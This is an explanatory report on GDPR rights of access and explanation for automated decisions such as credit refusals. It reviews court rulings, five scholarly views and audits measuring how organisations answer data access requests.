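# What audits of data access requests show about legal rights to an explanation of AI decisions

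## Access rights, explanation rights and how researchers test them

If a bank's software rejects someone's credit card application in the European Union, that person can write to the bank and ask why. This right comes from the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016), which has applied since May 2018. The GDPR lets anyone demand a copy of the data that an organisation holds on them. If software alone made an important decision about them, they can also demand some account of how it did so. Many other laws now contain similar rights. Since the 2010s, researchers and campaign groups have tested such rights by sending real requests and grading the responses.

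An automated system at Deutsche Kreditbank, a German bank, rejected a customer's credit card application despite the customer's good credit history and high income. When the customer asked why, the bank refused to give comprehensible information about the reasons, as the city of Berlin's website reported in *Data protection supervisor imposes 550,000 euros in fines*. Berlin's data protection authority (the public body that handles complaints and can fine organisations) fined the bank 300,000 euros in May 2023, according to Enforcement Tracker, an online database of GDPR penalties. Hamburg's authority fined another financial company in 2025 for much the same conduct, as the law firm Clyde & Co reported in *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information’s €492,000 Fine* (2025). Two fines don't show how often companies fail to explain such decisions, so researchers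 run tests.

### What the customer can demand

Under the GDPR, the controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, in this case the bank. An access request is a person's legal demand that a controller disclose the data it holds on them and how it uses that data. An explanation request is an access request that asks how an automated system reached a decision about the person.

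Article 12 requires the controller to answer without undue delay, and at the latest within one month. The controller can take two more months if requests are complex or numerous, but it must tell the person about the extension and the reasons for it within the first month. The reply must be "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible", in plain language, and normally free.

Under Article 15, the bank must confirm whether it is processing data on the customer and provide a copy. It must also tell the customer what the data are for, who receives them, how long the bank will keep them, where they came from if not from the customer, and what rights the customer has to correct or erase them or to complain. The copy must include more than what the customer entered on the application form. Custers and Heijne (2022), in *The right of access in automated decision-making*, note that the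 GDPR's examples of accessible data include doctors' diagnoses and assessments, and conclude that the right covers data an organisation has inferred about someone. A credit score the bank calculated itself would be inferred data.

Article 15(1)(h), the last item on Article 15's list, matters most for this customer. The controller must disclose whether it uses automated decision-making and, at least for the decisions that Article 22 regulates, give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the significance and expected consequences for the person.

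Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision, meaning one without meaningful human involvement, if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A bank that relies on the contract or on consent may automate its card decisions, but it must let the customer have a human intervene, give their side and contest the result.

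Recitals, the passages in the GDPR's preamble, guide the reading of the law without creating duties by themselves. Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a solely automated decision, and it includes "an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards people should have. Because those words do not appear in the articles, lawyers have argued for years over whether Article 15(1)(h) requires only a general explanation of how a system usually works, or also an individual explanation of how this customer's data led to this refusal. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU found "a genuine right to an explanation" in the provision. Recital 63 supports limits on explanations because it protects trade secrets, but it adds that they must not become a reason to refuse all information. Custers and Heijne found that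 controllers still use trade secrets to block or restrict requests.

This text may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would let controllers refuse or charge for abusive access requests (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). Depending on how regulators read "abusive", this could also affect researchers' test requests. The member states' governments announced their common position on the package in October 2026 (Council of the EU, 2026, *Digital rulebook*). The European Parliament should have its position in February 2027 (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*), and will then negotiate with the governments.

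### Timely, complete, meaningful, faithful

If the bank does reply, its letter can be good or bad in four separate ways, which people tend to conflate when they talk about "compliance".

Suppose the customer asks on 1 March and the first letter arrives on 20 March. The bank thanks the customer and links to its privacy policy, but provides no copy of the data, no list of recipients and no information about the refusal. The letter is timely but far from complete, because it does not cover everything the law requires.

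The customer complains, and the bank sends every record it has, with sources, recipients and storage periods. For the "logic involved", it sends the scoring formula with its forty coefficients. Someone checking the reply against the Article 15 list could tick every item, but the customer still has no idea what counted against them. The reply lacks a meaningful explanation, which is one that the person can understand and use to check, correct or contest the decision. The Court of Justice took this view in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, ruling that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. The judges reasoned from Article 22 that the information is mainly for contesting the decision, which people cannot do effectively unless they understand the reasons for it. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Automated credit assessment*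 (2025), a plain-language summary of the ruling by the court's press office, mentions one format that might work, which is to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result.

Suppose a bank tells a customer that it rejected their card application because they have lived at their address for less than a year, and that it would have approved the card if they had lived there for two. This explanation is clear, and the customer could act on it, for instance by showing that the bank has the wrong moving date. But if the software gave almost no weight to time at the address and rejected the application because of the postcode, the explanation is not faithful, meaning it does not correctly state what drove the system's output. The customer would then contest the wrong factor.

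Something like this seems to have happened to the woman in the Austrian case. A mobile phone operator refused her a contract worth 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked for the logic behind the assessment, the company gave her a score and said it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. But the score showed very good credit standing. The Vienna court handling her case saw clear indications that the information did not match the facts. It asked the Court of Justice whether information counts as meaningful only if it lets the person verify that the decision was actually based on what the company disclosed. The judges replied that the explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied". The law therefore requires explanations to be faithful, however hard that is to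 establish from outside.

A reply can fail one of these tests and still pass a later one. A formula in a long reply may be completely accurate but useless to the person who receives it, and the only good reply may not arrive until the fifth month.

### How an access audit works

An access audit is a study in which people send real requests to organisations and grade the replies. Ausloos and Dewitte (2018) ran one at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, between February and July 2017, and set out the procedure in detail in *Shattering one-way mirrors*. The GDPR did not yet apply, so they graded the replies mainly against the 1995 directive that it replaced.

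The auditors begin by choosing organisations. The Leuven list had 66 online services, most of them social media, sharing-economy platforms and online shops. Three students on an advanced law programme picked the services, largely from those they used themselves. This is a reasonable way to find services that matter to people, but the sample is not random, and Ausloos and Dewitte call the study exploratory. Its percentages describe those 66 services and are only weak evidence about others.

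Next, the auditors need requesters whose data the organisations hold. The students registered with each service, read its privacy policy and used it enough to generate some data. This is easy with a social network but much harder with explanation requests, because the organisation's software must have made a decision about the requester. Students cannot arrange to be refused a mortgage, so an audit of banks or insurers practically has to recruit existing customers.

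The auditors then use the same wording in every request, so that differences between replies come from the organisations rather than the letters. A good template cites the legal provision and asks for everything it covers. Some of the Leuven services still responded to a request for everything by asking which data the student wanted. Auditors must also decide whether to mention that the request is part of a study. When staff at one sharing-economy platform learned this, they replied that "real users never ask for this type of information" and deleted the account.

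After sending their requests, auditors log every date and follow up. The Leuven students sent reminders at least monthly, and for 87% of the services they had to take an extra step, such as a reminder or a clarification, before they got any reaction. The figure auditors report therefore depends heavily on how long they persist. An audit by persistent law students probably overstates what an ordinary customer, who gives up sooner, would get.

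In the last step, coding, the auditors turn the correspondence into comparable grades. After each stage, the students filled in a survey with counts (days until a reply, clicks to reach the instructions) and ratings on a five-point scale, which they explained in writing. The study's response rate was 74%, counting every service that had responded in some way by the end. The auditors considered 67% of those responses insufficient, so only about a quarter of the services, some 16 of the 66, gave a sufficient reply. The same audit could be accurately reported as showing that about three quarters of the services responded or that about three quarters failed to give a sufficient reply.

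Auditors see only the reply, not the system behind it. They can judge timeliness from the dates alone. To judge completeness, Ausloos and Dewitte compared what each service disclosed with what the students had entered at registration, and used a browser add-on to see which outside companies' trackers ran on the site. These checks can reveal omissions, such as a birth date the student had entered, but they cannot prove that a reply is complete, because the service may hold data the student does not know about. Ausloos and Dewitte suspected that some of the stalling was deliberate, but auditors cannot establish motive from the replies, since a service that handled its mail badly would send many of the same letters.

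### Why access audits count as evidence on explanations

The Leuven audit tested access to data, and Ausloos and Dewitte named explanation as one of the rights they hoped to test next. People on several sides already cite audits of this kind when they argue about explanation rights. They have a fair reason to, because explanation is legally one more item on the Article 15 list. A bank customer sends a request for an explanation to the same address as a request for a copy of their data, the bank has the same one month to respond, and the same authority takes the complaint if it doesn't. A company that ignores half the letters sent to its privacy inbox will presumably ignore letters about its scoring software as well.

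Custers and Heijne collected more direct evidence. They surveyed data protection authorities across 30 European countries, received completed surveys from 21 of them, and interviewed seven experts from privacy organisations. Respondents thought that controllers should provide most types of information about automated decisions on request, but reported that they rarely or never do. These respondents mostly hear about requests that went badly, so their testimony cannot replace a count of actual replies.

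Explanations differ from data in two ways that limit what audits of access requests can show about explanation rights. One is that somebody has to compose an explanation. A bank already has a customer's records in a database, but an explanation of why it refused the customer usually does not exist until someone decides what to put in it. If the bank used a simple points table, an employee can write the explanation in ten minutes. If it used a machine-learned model whose workings nobody can read directly, it will probably need a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the decision.

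*The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) used two such methods on an invented credit case. SHAP gives each fact about the applicant a positive or negative number, and the numbers add up to the gap between this applicant's result and the average one. If the average applicant scores 0.60 and this one scores 0.45, SHAP might assign +0.05 to income, −0.12 to a short time at the address and −0.08 to recent loan applications, which add up to −0.15. The other method, a contrastive explanation, points to a similar applicant whom the model would have accepted. Both can describe the same refusal but leave the customer with different ideas about what to do next. The legal experts in the study, nine by questionnaire and six in interviews, found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. The group was small, but its members work on law and AI,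 and a bank's customers are unlikely to find such output easier to understand.

The other difference is that an explanation is harder to check. The Leuven students knew their own birth dates, but a refused applicant has no comparable knowledge of how a scoring model works. In the Austrian case, the Vienna court appointed an expert to determine what the company would have to disclose. The expert required at least the woman's data, the formula, the value she had received on each factor, and the intervals within which different data earn the same value. So that she could verify this information, the expert also wanted a list of the scores the company had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. Such a list can expose other people's data and what the company regards as its trade secrets. The Court of Justice ruled that a controller that objects on these grounds must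 give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much of it the applicant may see.

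## Five views of what the access audits predict

The Leuven students asked services for data and got a sufficient reply from about a quarter of them. Lawyers, campaigners, companies and computer scientists have made at least five different predictions about what this result implies for explanations of AI decisions. Few of them dispute the numbers, but they disagree about why the replies are poor and how much a better reply would help.

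### Too much work for one person

In *Slave to the Algorithm*, published in 2017, the year before the GDPR applied, Edwards and Veale warned that explanation rights could create a "transparency fallacy". They based the idea on how consent already worked online. A visitor to a website ticks a box without reading the linked privacy policy, and the company gains legal cover for collecting data on terms the visitor could not negotiate. Edwards and Veale feared that companies would likewise meet their duty to explain by sending a letter that left the person no better off.

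An applicant refused by a bank has to notice that software made the decision, write to the right organisation, interpret the reply and work out whether it reveals anything wrong. Edwards and Veale wrote that most people are too "time-poor, resource-poor" and short of expertise to do this. Those who manage it still have to challenge the bank alone. When Edwards and Veale were writing, many EU countries had no general system of class actions, and legal aid was shrinking. Data protection authorities lacked money and technical staff, and the British one had come to treat spam and cold calls more as general social problems than as individual complaints to pursue. The GDPR lets other organisations bring cases, but they cannot claim compensation without a person's mandate.

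Edwards and Veale also doubted that most people want an explanation. A Spaniard, Mr Costeja González, took Google to the EU's highest court because a search for his name led to an old newspaper page about a debt he had long since repaid. He wanted the link removed and apparently had no interest in why Google's software ranked it so high. They conceded that credit is different, because an explanation may help someone overturn a machine's refusal. That exception applies to the German and Austrian disputes in the previous section, which were both about credit.

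Edwards and Veale (2018) wrote in *Enslaving the Algorithm* that meaningful information about a system's logic is more feasible than people think, but that a right to it risks "an illusion of remedy". They would put more effort into duties that apply even if no one complains. Under the GDPR, a controller planning a high-risk system must assess its effects before launch. If the assessment shows a high risk, the controller must consult the data protection authority, which can ban the system. Edwards and Veale also hoped for certification schemes and for outside bodies that would review whole systems, though they admitted that all these measures could turn into form-filling.

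Their prediction assumes that the recipient is the main obstacle, so even good letters would change little. The Leuven students had to follow up with most of the services, which is consistent with the view that only persistent people can use the right. But auditors grade what organisations send, not what ordinary customers do with a good explanation, so access audits cannot show that customers would fail to use one.

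### Unclear law and weak enforcement

A more hopeful reading is that companies send poor replies because they do not know what the law requires and have little to fear if they get it wrong. Lawmakers, courts and authorities can change both. The law on explanations was unclear when the GDPR began to apply, and in 2017 scholars disagreed about whether the regulation contained a right to an explanation.

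Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman began the dispute with a short paper claiming that the GDPR creates a right to an explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* that the law grants only a "right to be informed", meaning a general explanation. They pointed out that Articles 13 and 14 require controllers to inform people when they collect the data, before there is any decision to explain. An individual explanation appears only in Recital 71, which is not binding, and they thought lawmakers had put it there on purpose. The European Parliament's 2013 version included a right to an explanation in the binding text, the member states' 2014 draft moved it to a recital, and the final law kept it there. They also read the right of access in Article 15 as covering only how the system works in general. They added that authorities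 cannot fairly fine a company for breaching a duty the law does not state precisely.

Selbst and Powles, in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, replied that Articles 13 to 15 already contained the right, because "meaningful information about the logic involved" is an explanation whatever one calls it. They also disputed the distinction between general and individual explanations. A trained model generally gives the same output for the same input, so anyone with a complete account of the model and the applicant's data can work out why it refused that applicant. They thought the title of the rival paper by Wachter and colleagues was dangerous, because the first company to face a lawsuit would cite it to weaken its duty, even though that paper accepted a right to a general explanation. The Court of Justice settled the main point in 2025 by recognising the right. For the GDPR's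 first seven years, a company that sent only a general explanation could cite respectable scholars in its defence, so audits from those years tested companies under unsettled law.

Selbst and Powles proposed to judge an explanation by what the person can do with it. At a minimum, someone refused a loan should understand the decision well enough to tell whether they have a discrimination claim. They would not prescribe a method, because a rule that every company must list the main factors, for example, could keep out complex models that a company can usefully explain in another way. But they held that if the law requires something a technology cannot provide, companies cannot lawfully use that technology. AlgoSoc (2024), a Dutch research programme, noted that the Advocate General, who gives the Court of Justice a reasoned opinion before it rules, took a similar approach in the Austrian case.

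The case about enforcement comes mainly from noyb, an Austrian group that campaigns and litigates on privacy. Its *Digital Omnibus reality check* (2026) covers access requests from the group's own legal cases since 2018, of which about one in six got a satisfactory reply. noyb blames companies that break the law and authorities that let them. Its cases probably lean towards companies it already had reason to pursue, but noyb expects that people without lawyers, or without the time for repeated follow-ups, would do worse. Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, a law professor, put similar weight on enforcement in a study for the Council of Europe, *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2018). He concluded that data protection law could help fight illegal discrimination by AI "if effectively enforced".

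Companies answer access requests badly, even though the duty to send someone a copy of their data is much clearer than the duty to explain a decision, and Europeans had a right of access long before the GDPR. This weakens the view that unclear law is mostly to blame. Clearer wording on explanations probably would not be enough, and the hopeful reading depends on companies responding to complaints, fines and court orders.

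### Many requests put together

René Mahieu, Hadi Asghari and Michel van Eeten argued in *Collectively exercising the right of access* (2018) that people should work together on access requests. People who send similar requests can share and compare the replies to see which organisations answer fully, and as a group they have more leverage than each has alone.

The gain could be larger for explanations. Suppose a lender refuses 300 people, and each asks for their data and the reasons. One applicant learns from their letter that their "address history" counted against them, which sounds harmless. Comparing all 300 letters might show that applicants with the same income and debts got different scores in different postcodes, which nobody could have found from a single letter, even an honest one.

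Edwards and Veale, who had little faith in individual requests, argued that data protection law gives rights to individuals, while the harm from these systems typically comes from how they classify groups. They described a 2013 experiment in which Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard researcher, tested the adverts that Google delivered with searches for 2,184 names associated with different racial groups. On one of the two websites she studied, a name associated with Black people was 25% more likely to bring up an advert suggesting an arrest record. A person who saw one such advert could not have known this. Sweeney's work shows that comparing many results can reveal such patterns, but she ran the searches herself instead of relying on companies' replies, so it does not show that access requests would supply the data needed for a comparison.

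Pooling might also solve a circular problem that Edwards and Veale found in the GDPR. The law has stricter rules for solely automated decisions based on sensitive data such as race, and someone who knew that a system had used such data might be able to claim an explanation under those rules. But the person may first need an explanation to find out which data the system used. A group could look for signs of race in the results before getting an explanation.

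Pooling access letters works only if enough people join and the replies contain comparable facts. If the lender sends all 300 applicants the same paragraph from its privacy policy, the group can prove that the lender is stonewalling, which may help in a complaint, but it learns nothing about the scoring. The people who join may also differ from the lender's other applicants. Edwards and Veale doubted a related scheme, in which people whom a model has grouped together would all withdraw their data. They thought it would be extremely difficult to organise and likely to make members reveal private facts to one another. Pooling access letters would have some of the same problems.

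### Short answers that may be good enough

Companies and their defenders object to how auditors grade replies. They say auditors mark replies as failures for being short, though a short reply may be all that the law requires and the customer needs.

Suppose a customer asks how an insurer set the price of their home insurance. The insurer replies that it considers the home's location, building type and size, and whether the customer has made claims, but it gives no weights or formula. An auditor looking for a complete account of the logic would mark this down, but most customers would probably feel they had learned how the pricing works.

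In *The Shadows and Shallows of Explanation* (1998), Robert Wilson and Frank Keil observed that most everyday explanations are surprisingly shallow, and asked why people accept them anyway. Part of their answer was that people have a sense of which properties matter in a given domain. Location matters a great deal in human affairs, for instance, so mentioning it is informative even without a mechanism. People also have a sense of how things tend to behave, whether someone's intentions are involved, and whether causes work one after another or all at once. They can use this knowledge to make sense of a short reply, so an insurer need not spell out why a house beside a river costs more to insure.

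Official guidance gives the companies some support. SCL, the website of a British society for technology lawyers, quotes advice that a company should find simple ways to give its rationale or criteria "without necessarily always attempting a complex explanation of the algorithms". AlgoSoc reported that the Advocate General in the Austrian case did not think the company had to disclose its algorithm either, partly because most people could not understand it. But in their 2017 draft guidance, which Selbst and Powles quote, the European data protection authorities also told companies to supply the mathematics where experts need it to verify a decision.

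The companies' other argument is that explaining decisions is a burden. An insurer has to find someone who understands the pricing model and can write plainly, and then decide how much to reveal to competitors. The customer may only be curious, or may want material for an unrelated dispute. The European Commission took up the complaint about misuse in its 2025 reform proposal. By noyb's account, the Commission cites widespread abuse to justify limiting access requests to "data protection purposes." noyb opposes the change. Its example is an employee who requests a record of their working hours to prove that the employer owes them pay. An employer might call that abuse, but noyb considers it a proper use of the right. In noyb's own survey, over 70% of companies' data protection officers said that such requests create no significant workload. noyb has a stake in the dispute, but the officers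 it surveyed see the requests firsthand.

Wilson and Keil's point is about what people accept, so it helps the companies less than it first seems to. A customer can be satisfied with a shallow explanation and still be unable to tell whether the insurer used the wrong address. The Court of Justice has since tied the explanation to the person's ability to contest the decision, which is harder to achieve than satisfying them. The companies' case is therefore strongest where little is at stake or where the customer can easily spot an error in the listed factors. It is weak for someone like the woman in Austria, whose score was inconsistent with her refusal.

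### A clear letter can still be wrong

People who study explanation methods worry instead that the best letters in an audit may be false, and that someone who reads only the letters would not know.

The problem starts with how companies produce such explanations. Suppose a lender's model weighs 200 facts about each applicant in ways that nobody can follow. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, a philosophy article, notes that even the designers of such systems typically cannot understand how they operate. So the lender runs many applications through the model and fits a simple points table with five factors to its answers. This is one kind of post-hoc explanation. Computer scientists measure how closely the table mimics the model, which they call its fidelity. Say the table reaches the same decision as the model for 95 applicants in 100. It cannot account for the model's decisions on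 the other five. Even for the 95, the table may reach the same decision for different reasons.

Edwards and Veale argued that some gap of this kind is inherent in the method, because a lender would have no reason to use a complicated model if a simple table matched it perfectly. They added that a simplified version fits unusual cases poorly, as a straight line through scattered points misses the outliers. People with unusual records may also be the ones who get surprising refusals and ask why. The explanations would then be worst for the people most likely to request them. When Edwards and Veale wrote, no one had tested whether this happens.

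One response is to make narrower statements that someone can test. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed telling people what would have changed their result, the format that the Court of Justice's press office later mentioned. A lender might write that it would have approved the loan at an income of 30,000 euros. Anyone who can run the model with that income can check whether this is true. A refused applicant usually cannot run it, and a true statement may still leave out an easier change that would also have worked.

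The law requires explanations to be both simple and verifiable but does not specify how to combine the two. The Advocate General wanted explanations to be short and plain, but also to let people verify objectively that the stated method leads to the stated result. AlgoSoc pointed out that these demands conflict when the model is complex. Anonymised examples of similar applicants might help people understand a result, but they would not prove anything about a particular refusal. AlgoSoc thought that a strict duty of verification might push organisations towards simpler models for important decisions. Selbst and Powles had made a similar point about technologies that cannot meet the law's demands.

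If this worry is right, audits can show that an organisation has failed, for example by sending nothing, but they cannot confirm that the explanations people receive are true. Response rates could rise and the letters could become clear and friendly without people getting the truth. How much this matters depends on how often explanations are unfaithful in practice, and on whether an outsider with access to the model, such as an authority or a court's expert, could detect the unfaithful ones.

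### Where the five views part

Seven questions separate these predictions, and evidence exists on most of them.

- Do organisations answer access requests? If most of them reply promptly and completely, the companies' defenders gain and noyb loses its main charge. Poor replies fit both noyb's account and that of Edwards and Veale, so they cannot decide between weak enforcement and a right that asks too much of individuals. A clear improvement since 2018 would favour the hopeful reading of the law.

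- Do replies to explanation requests address the logic of the decision? If companies send the data properly but skip the logic, the trouble lies with explanations in particular, and unclear law becomes a more likely cause. Standard paragraphs that ignore the question would fit the empty letters that Edwards and Veale feared. Short replies that name the real factors would help the companies' case.

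- Are the refusals lawful? A company may point to human involvement in the decision or to trade secrets. If most refusals stand up on such grounds, the companies are right that auditors grade too harshly, and tougher enforcement of the present law would achieve little. If most do not, noyb's diagnosis gains.

- Can anyone check whether an explanation is true? If even experts with access to the model cannot, the computer scientists' worry outweighs everything the audits measure. Pooled requests would lose much of their value as well, since a hundred false explanations are no better than one. If experts can check cheaply, Selbst and Powles gain, because courts and authorities could then enforce faithful explanations.

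- Does pressure help? The hopeful reading needs complaints, fines and court orders to produce better explanations, and not only for the person who sued. If companies pay the fine and go on sending the same letter, the case for putting duties on the system before launch gets stronger.

- Do groups do better than individuals? Mahieu, Asghari and van Eeten gain if people who pool their replies find out things about a system that none of them could have found alone. If companies put groups off as easily as they put off single customers, the pessimism of Edwards and Veale extends to collective requests too.

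- Do newer laws work differently? Several governments have written explanation duties in more definite words than the GDPR's. Better replies under those laws would suggest that the GDPR's vagueness was doing real harm. If the letters stay the same, clearer wording was not the cure. Laws that have a public body inspect the system itself could also answer the worry about false explanations, which no change to the letters alone can do.

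## Do organisations answer access requests?

Most organisations send some reply to access requests, but few send a good one. Response rates in the audits range from just over half to above 90%, depending on whom the auditors wrote to and how they counted. In audits that also graded the replies, between a sixth and two fifths of the organisations sent acceptable ones. These results support noyb's main charge against companies, although its own figure may overstate how badly companies in general perform.

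### How many reply at all

The first large test predates the GDPR. In 2015, L'Hoiry and Norris described how researchers in ten European countries sent and followed up 184 access requests, and what restrictions they met. The term "visibility paradox" comes from their work. It means that people often have to give an organisation more data, such as a copy of an identity card, before they can see what it holds on them.

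The Leuven audit of 2017 reached its 74% response rate only after five months, when Ausloos and Dewitte stopped collecting responses. More than a third of the responses took over 30 days. No service sent a complete answer in its first letter.

The GDPR gave companies two years to prepare before it applied. Urban, Pohlmann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Usefulness of Subject Access Requests*, tested advertising companies less than a month after it did. They visited 500 popular websites and recorded which outside companies' trackers appeared most often and which companies most often matched their cookies with each other's. This produced a list of 36 companies, most of them unfamiliar to ordinary web users. In June 2018 they sent each one an access request, quoting the identifier from the cookie it had set in their browser. Of the 36 companies, 21 (58%) either sent data or said they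 held none, although the poster reporting the study gives the share as 54%. More than 58% of the companies missed the 30-day deadline.

Websites with registered users did somewhat better. Bufalieri, La Morgia and colleagues (2020), in *GDPR*, used a ranking of the most popular sites in each category, opened an account on every site that allowed it, and used the accounts for a while so that there would be data to request. They added a few banks, transport companies, mobile operators and advertising trackers, for a total of 341 controllers. The 212 that eventually supplied data took 16.4 days on average. Another 92 neither answered nor asked for more time within 30 days, and 13 refused because they thought the GDPR did not apply to them. All 13 had privacy policies that said nothing about users' rights. About three quarters of the sites whose policies mentioned those rights sent data, compared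 with about a third of the others.

Little had changed five years after the GDPR took effect. For *Needle in the Haystack*, Pöhn, Mörsdorf and Hommel (2023) sent requests to 27 websites and apps, including Facebook, Amazon and several German services, between September 2022 and March 2023. Seventeen supplied data and six never answered.

The largest recent test, from the University of California, Irvine, concerns data brokers, companies that collect and sell data on people who have never been their customers. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) gives residents a right of access much like the European one and allows 45 days for a reply. Brokers must also register with the state, so auditors, unusually, had a list of the whole industry and did not need to sample. van Kempen, Bagayatkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance*, worked through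 all 543 entries from late 2024 to early 2025, with one of the researchers requesting their own data each time. After removing duplicates and brokers they could not contact, they had 454 requests. Of these, 195 (43%) never got an answer, including 69 where the broker had confirmed receipt. Only 51.5% of the brokers answered on time.

Other companies under the same law have done better. Samarin and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons in VCR Repair*, got responses from 81% of the 109 Android app developers they could contact, according to van Kempen and colleagues' comparison of earlier audits. Brokers also seem to handle people's other rights badly. *Let My Data Go* (2026) tested them with opt-out and deletion requests in the names of invented people, and also found significant non-compliance.

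### How many reply properly

A response rate counts a letter that says "we hold nothing on you" the same as one with ten years of records. In California, 259 brokers responded, but only 22 sent any personal data. Two of these replies were substantial, one a credit report and the other a file of car insurance records. Six brokers sent a copy of the researcher's public LinkedIn profile, and five appear to have sent back details from the request itself.

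Most of the other brokers said they had no data. This may be true, because brokers specialise and nobody appears in every database. The law also lets them leave out public information and anything they collected more than a year ago. But van Kempen and colleagues could not check. One broker that never answered evidently did have data, because its multiple-choice identity check included the researcher's exact current address as an option.

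Companies that send data tend to send only the most obvious records. Bufalieri and colleagues found that every online shop in their audit returned their past orders, but only one returned the searches they had made on its site. The other shops presumably had search data too, since shops use it to choose adverts. Only six controllers mentioned the third-party trackers on their pages.

Pöhn and colleagues found that 17 of the 27 websites (63%) provided data, and that 16 (59.3%) provided none or did not provide it as Article 15 requires. These groups overlap. Only 11 websites (41%) met the requirement, so six of the 17 must have sent data that fell short.

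A reply can also contain the right data in an unusable form. One advertising company sent Urban and colleagues a spreadsheet with columns named c1 to c36 and no key. The researchers then showed 490 people examples of what such companies disclose. About three quarters said they understood the lists of inferred interests, such as "Parenting - Millennial Mom", and found them helpful, but only 39% found the technical logs helpful. Respondents were looking at a stranger's data and rating their own understanding, so both formats may be less useful than these figures suggest.

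noyb graded most severely. Of its 121 requests, it counted 16.5% as satisfactorily answered, 53.7% as incompletely answered and almost 30% as unanswered.

The table compares the main audits. In an early one, *Obtaining personal data and asking for erasure*, Herrmann and Lindemann (2016) wrote twice to each app maker they tested.

| Audit | Requests sent | Organisations | Replied or sent data | Replied properly, by the auditors' standard |
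|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herrmann and Lindemann | by early 2016 | 144 app makers | 55%, then 61% | 22%, then 43% |
| Ausloos and Dewitte | 2017 | 66 online services | 74% replied | about a quarter |
| Urban and colleagues | June 2018 | 36 advertising companies | 58% sent data or said they had none | not graded |
| Bufalieri and colleagues | 2019 or later | 326 controllers, mostly websites | 65% sent data | not graded |
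| Pöhn and colleagues | 2022–23 | 27 websites and apps | 63% sent data | 41% |
| van Kempen and colleagues | 2024–25 | 454 data brokers | 57% replied | not graded |
| noyb | 2018–2026 | 121 requests from its cases | about 70% replied | 16.5% |

### What noyb's one in six can tell us

noyb's percentages correspond to 20 satisfactory replies, 65 incomplete ones and 36 silences. People often ask of such a figure whether 121 requests are enough, and that is easy to work out.

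Suppose noyb had drawn its 121 requests at random from all the access requests that Europeans send. The standard error, which measures how much the result would vary between draws, would be √(0.165 × 0.835 ÷ 121), or about 3.4 percentage points. The simplest 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 10% to 23%. Wilson's method, which statisticians prefer when the number of successes is small, gives 11% to 24%. A random sample of 121 would therefore be large enough to show that most requests don't get a satisfactory reply, since even at the top of the interval about three quarters would not.

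But noyb counted requests from its own legal cases, not a random sample, and a request is more likely to be part of a legal case if the company behaved badly. An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 1,000 people send requests to companies and 600 get a proper reply. The other 400 all become noyb cases, as do 80 of the 600, who have a different complaint. noyb's files would then contain 480 requests, of which 80, or 17%, were properly answered. That is almost exactly the share noyb reported, although companies properly answered 60% of all requests in this example.

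Nobody knows how strong this effect is in noyb's files. A larger sample would not remove it, but only narrow the interval around the same skewed number. noyb limited itself to two complaints per company so that a few much-disputed firms could not dominate the count. Its staff also follow up more persistently than most people would, which pushes the figure the other way. The interval of 11% to 24% does not account for either bias. noyb's count is good evidence that many companies, including large ones with lawyers and automated tools, fail to answer properly even when a campaign group is pressing them. It is close to useless as an estimate for companies in general, and the 41% from Pöhn and colleagues, based on only 27 websites, is not much better.

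### Why the percentages differ so much

Some of the spread comes from the choice of denominator. Bufalieri and colleagues listed 341 controllers, found a way to make a request to 332 and asked 326. The 212 that supplied data are 62%, 64% or 65% of these totals, respectively. These differences are small, but the exclusions almost always favour the organisations. Pöhn and colleagues left out Telegram because its request tool did not work, and PayPal because it demanded a copy of an identity document. Counting both as failures would lower the share that sent data from 63% to 59%. Van Kempen and colleagues set aside 29 brokers with dead websites, missing contact details, bouncing email addresses and similar faults, although they classed these brokers as non-compliant. Including them raises the share that failed to answer from 43% to 46%.

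Auditors also disagree about what counts as a response. Urban and colleagues treated "we hold no data on you" as a success, which is reasonable if it is true. In another audit, listed in a table by van Kempen and colleagues, researchers identified themselves to websites only by their IP address, the number that marks a device's internet connection. The table gives a response rate of 57% for that audit, although every request failed.

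How long the auditors wait and how hard they push matters more than any of this. If the Leuven students had stopped after 30 days, their response rate would have been about 47% instead of 74%. Herrmann and Lindemann's first, informal enquiry got a satisfactory answer from 22% of app makers. A second, more formal one raised this to 43%, but the share that stayed silent fell only from 45% to 39%. The formal letter therefore worked mainly on companies that had already replied, but unsatisfactorily. This fits Edwards and Veale's fear that the right works for people who know how to insist on it.

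Identity checks stop some requests. In June 2018 six of the advertising companies asked for an identity card, and four asked for a signed affidavit that the cookie belonged to the requester alone. None of their privacy policies had mentioned the affidavit. One company took seven days to ask for it and five more days to say it would now "start the process". In California 45 brokers asked for sensitive information such as a government ID, a selfie or a social security number. The researcher supplied whatever the brokers asked for. More requests would have failed if the researcher had refused, as many ordinary people would.

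Companies have a reason to check a requester's identity. Bufalieri and colleagues found that 8.9% of controllers would disclose a user's data no matter who was asking. One Georgia-based broker on California's register sent the researcher insurance records that included seven of the eight characters of a housemate's driving licence number. A company that refuses to send data to a stranger may be protecting someone, but the refusal still lowers its response rate.

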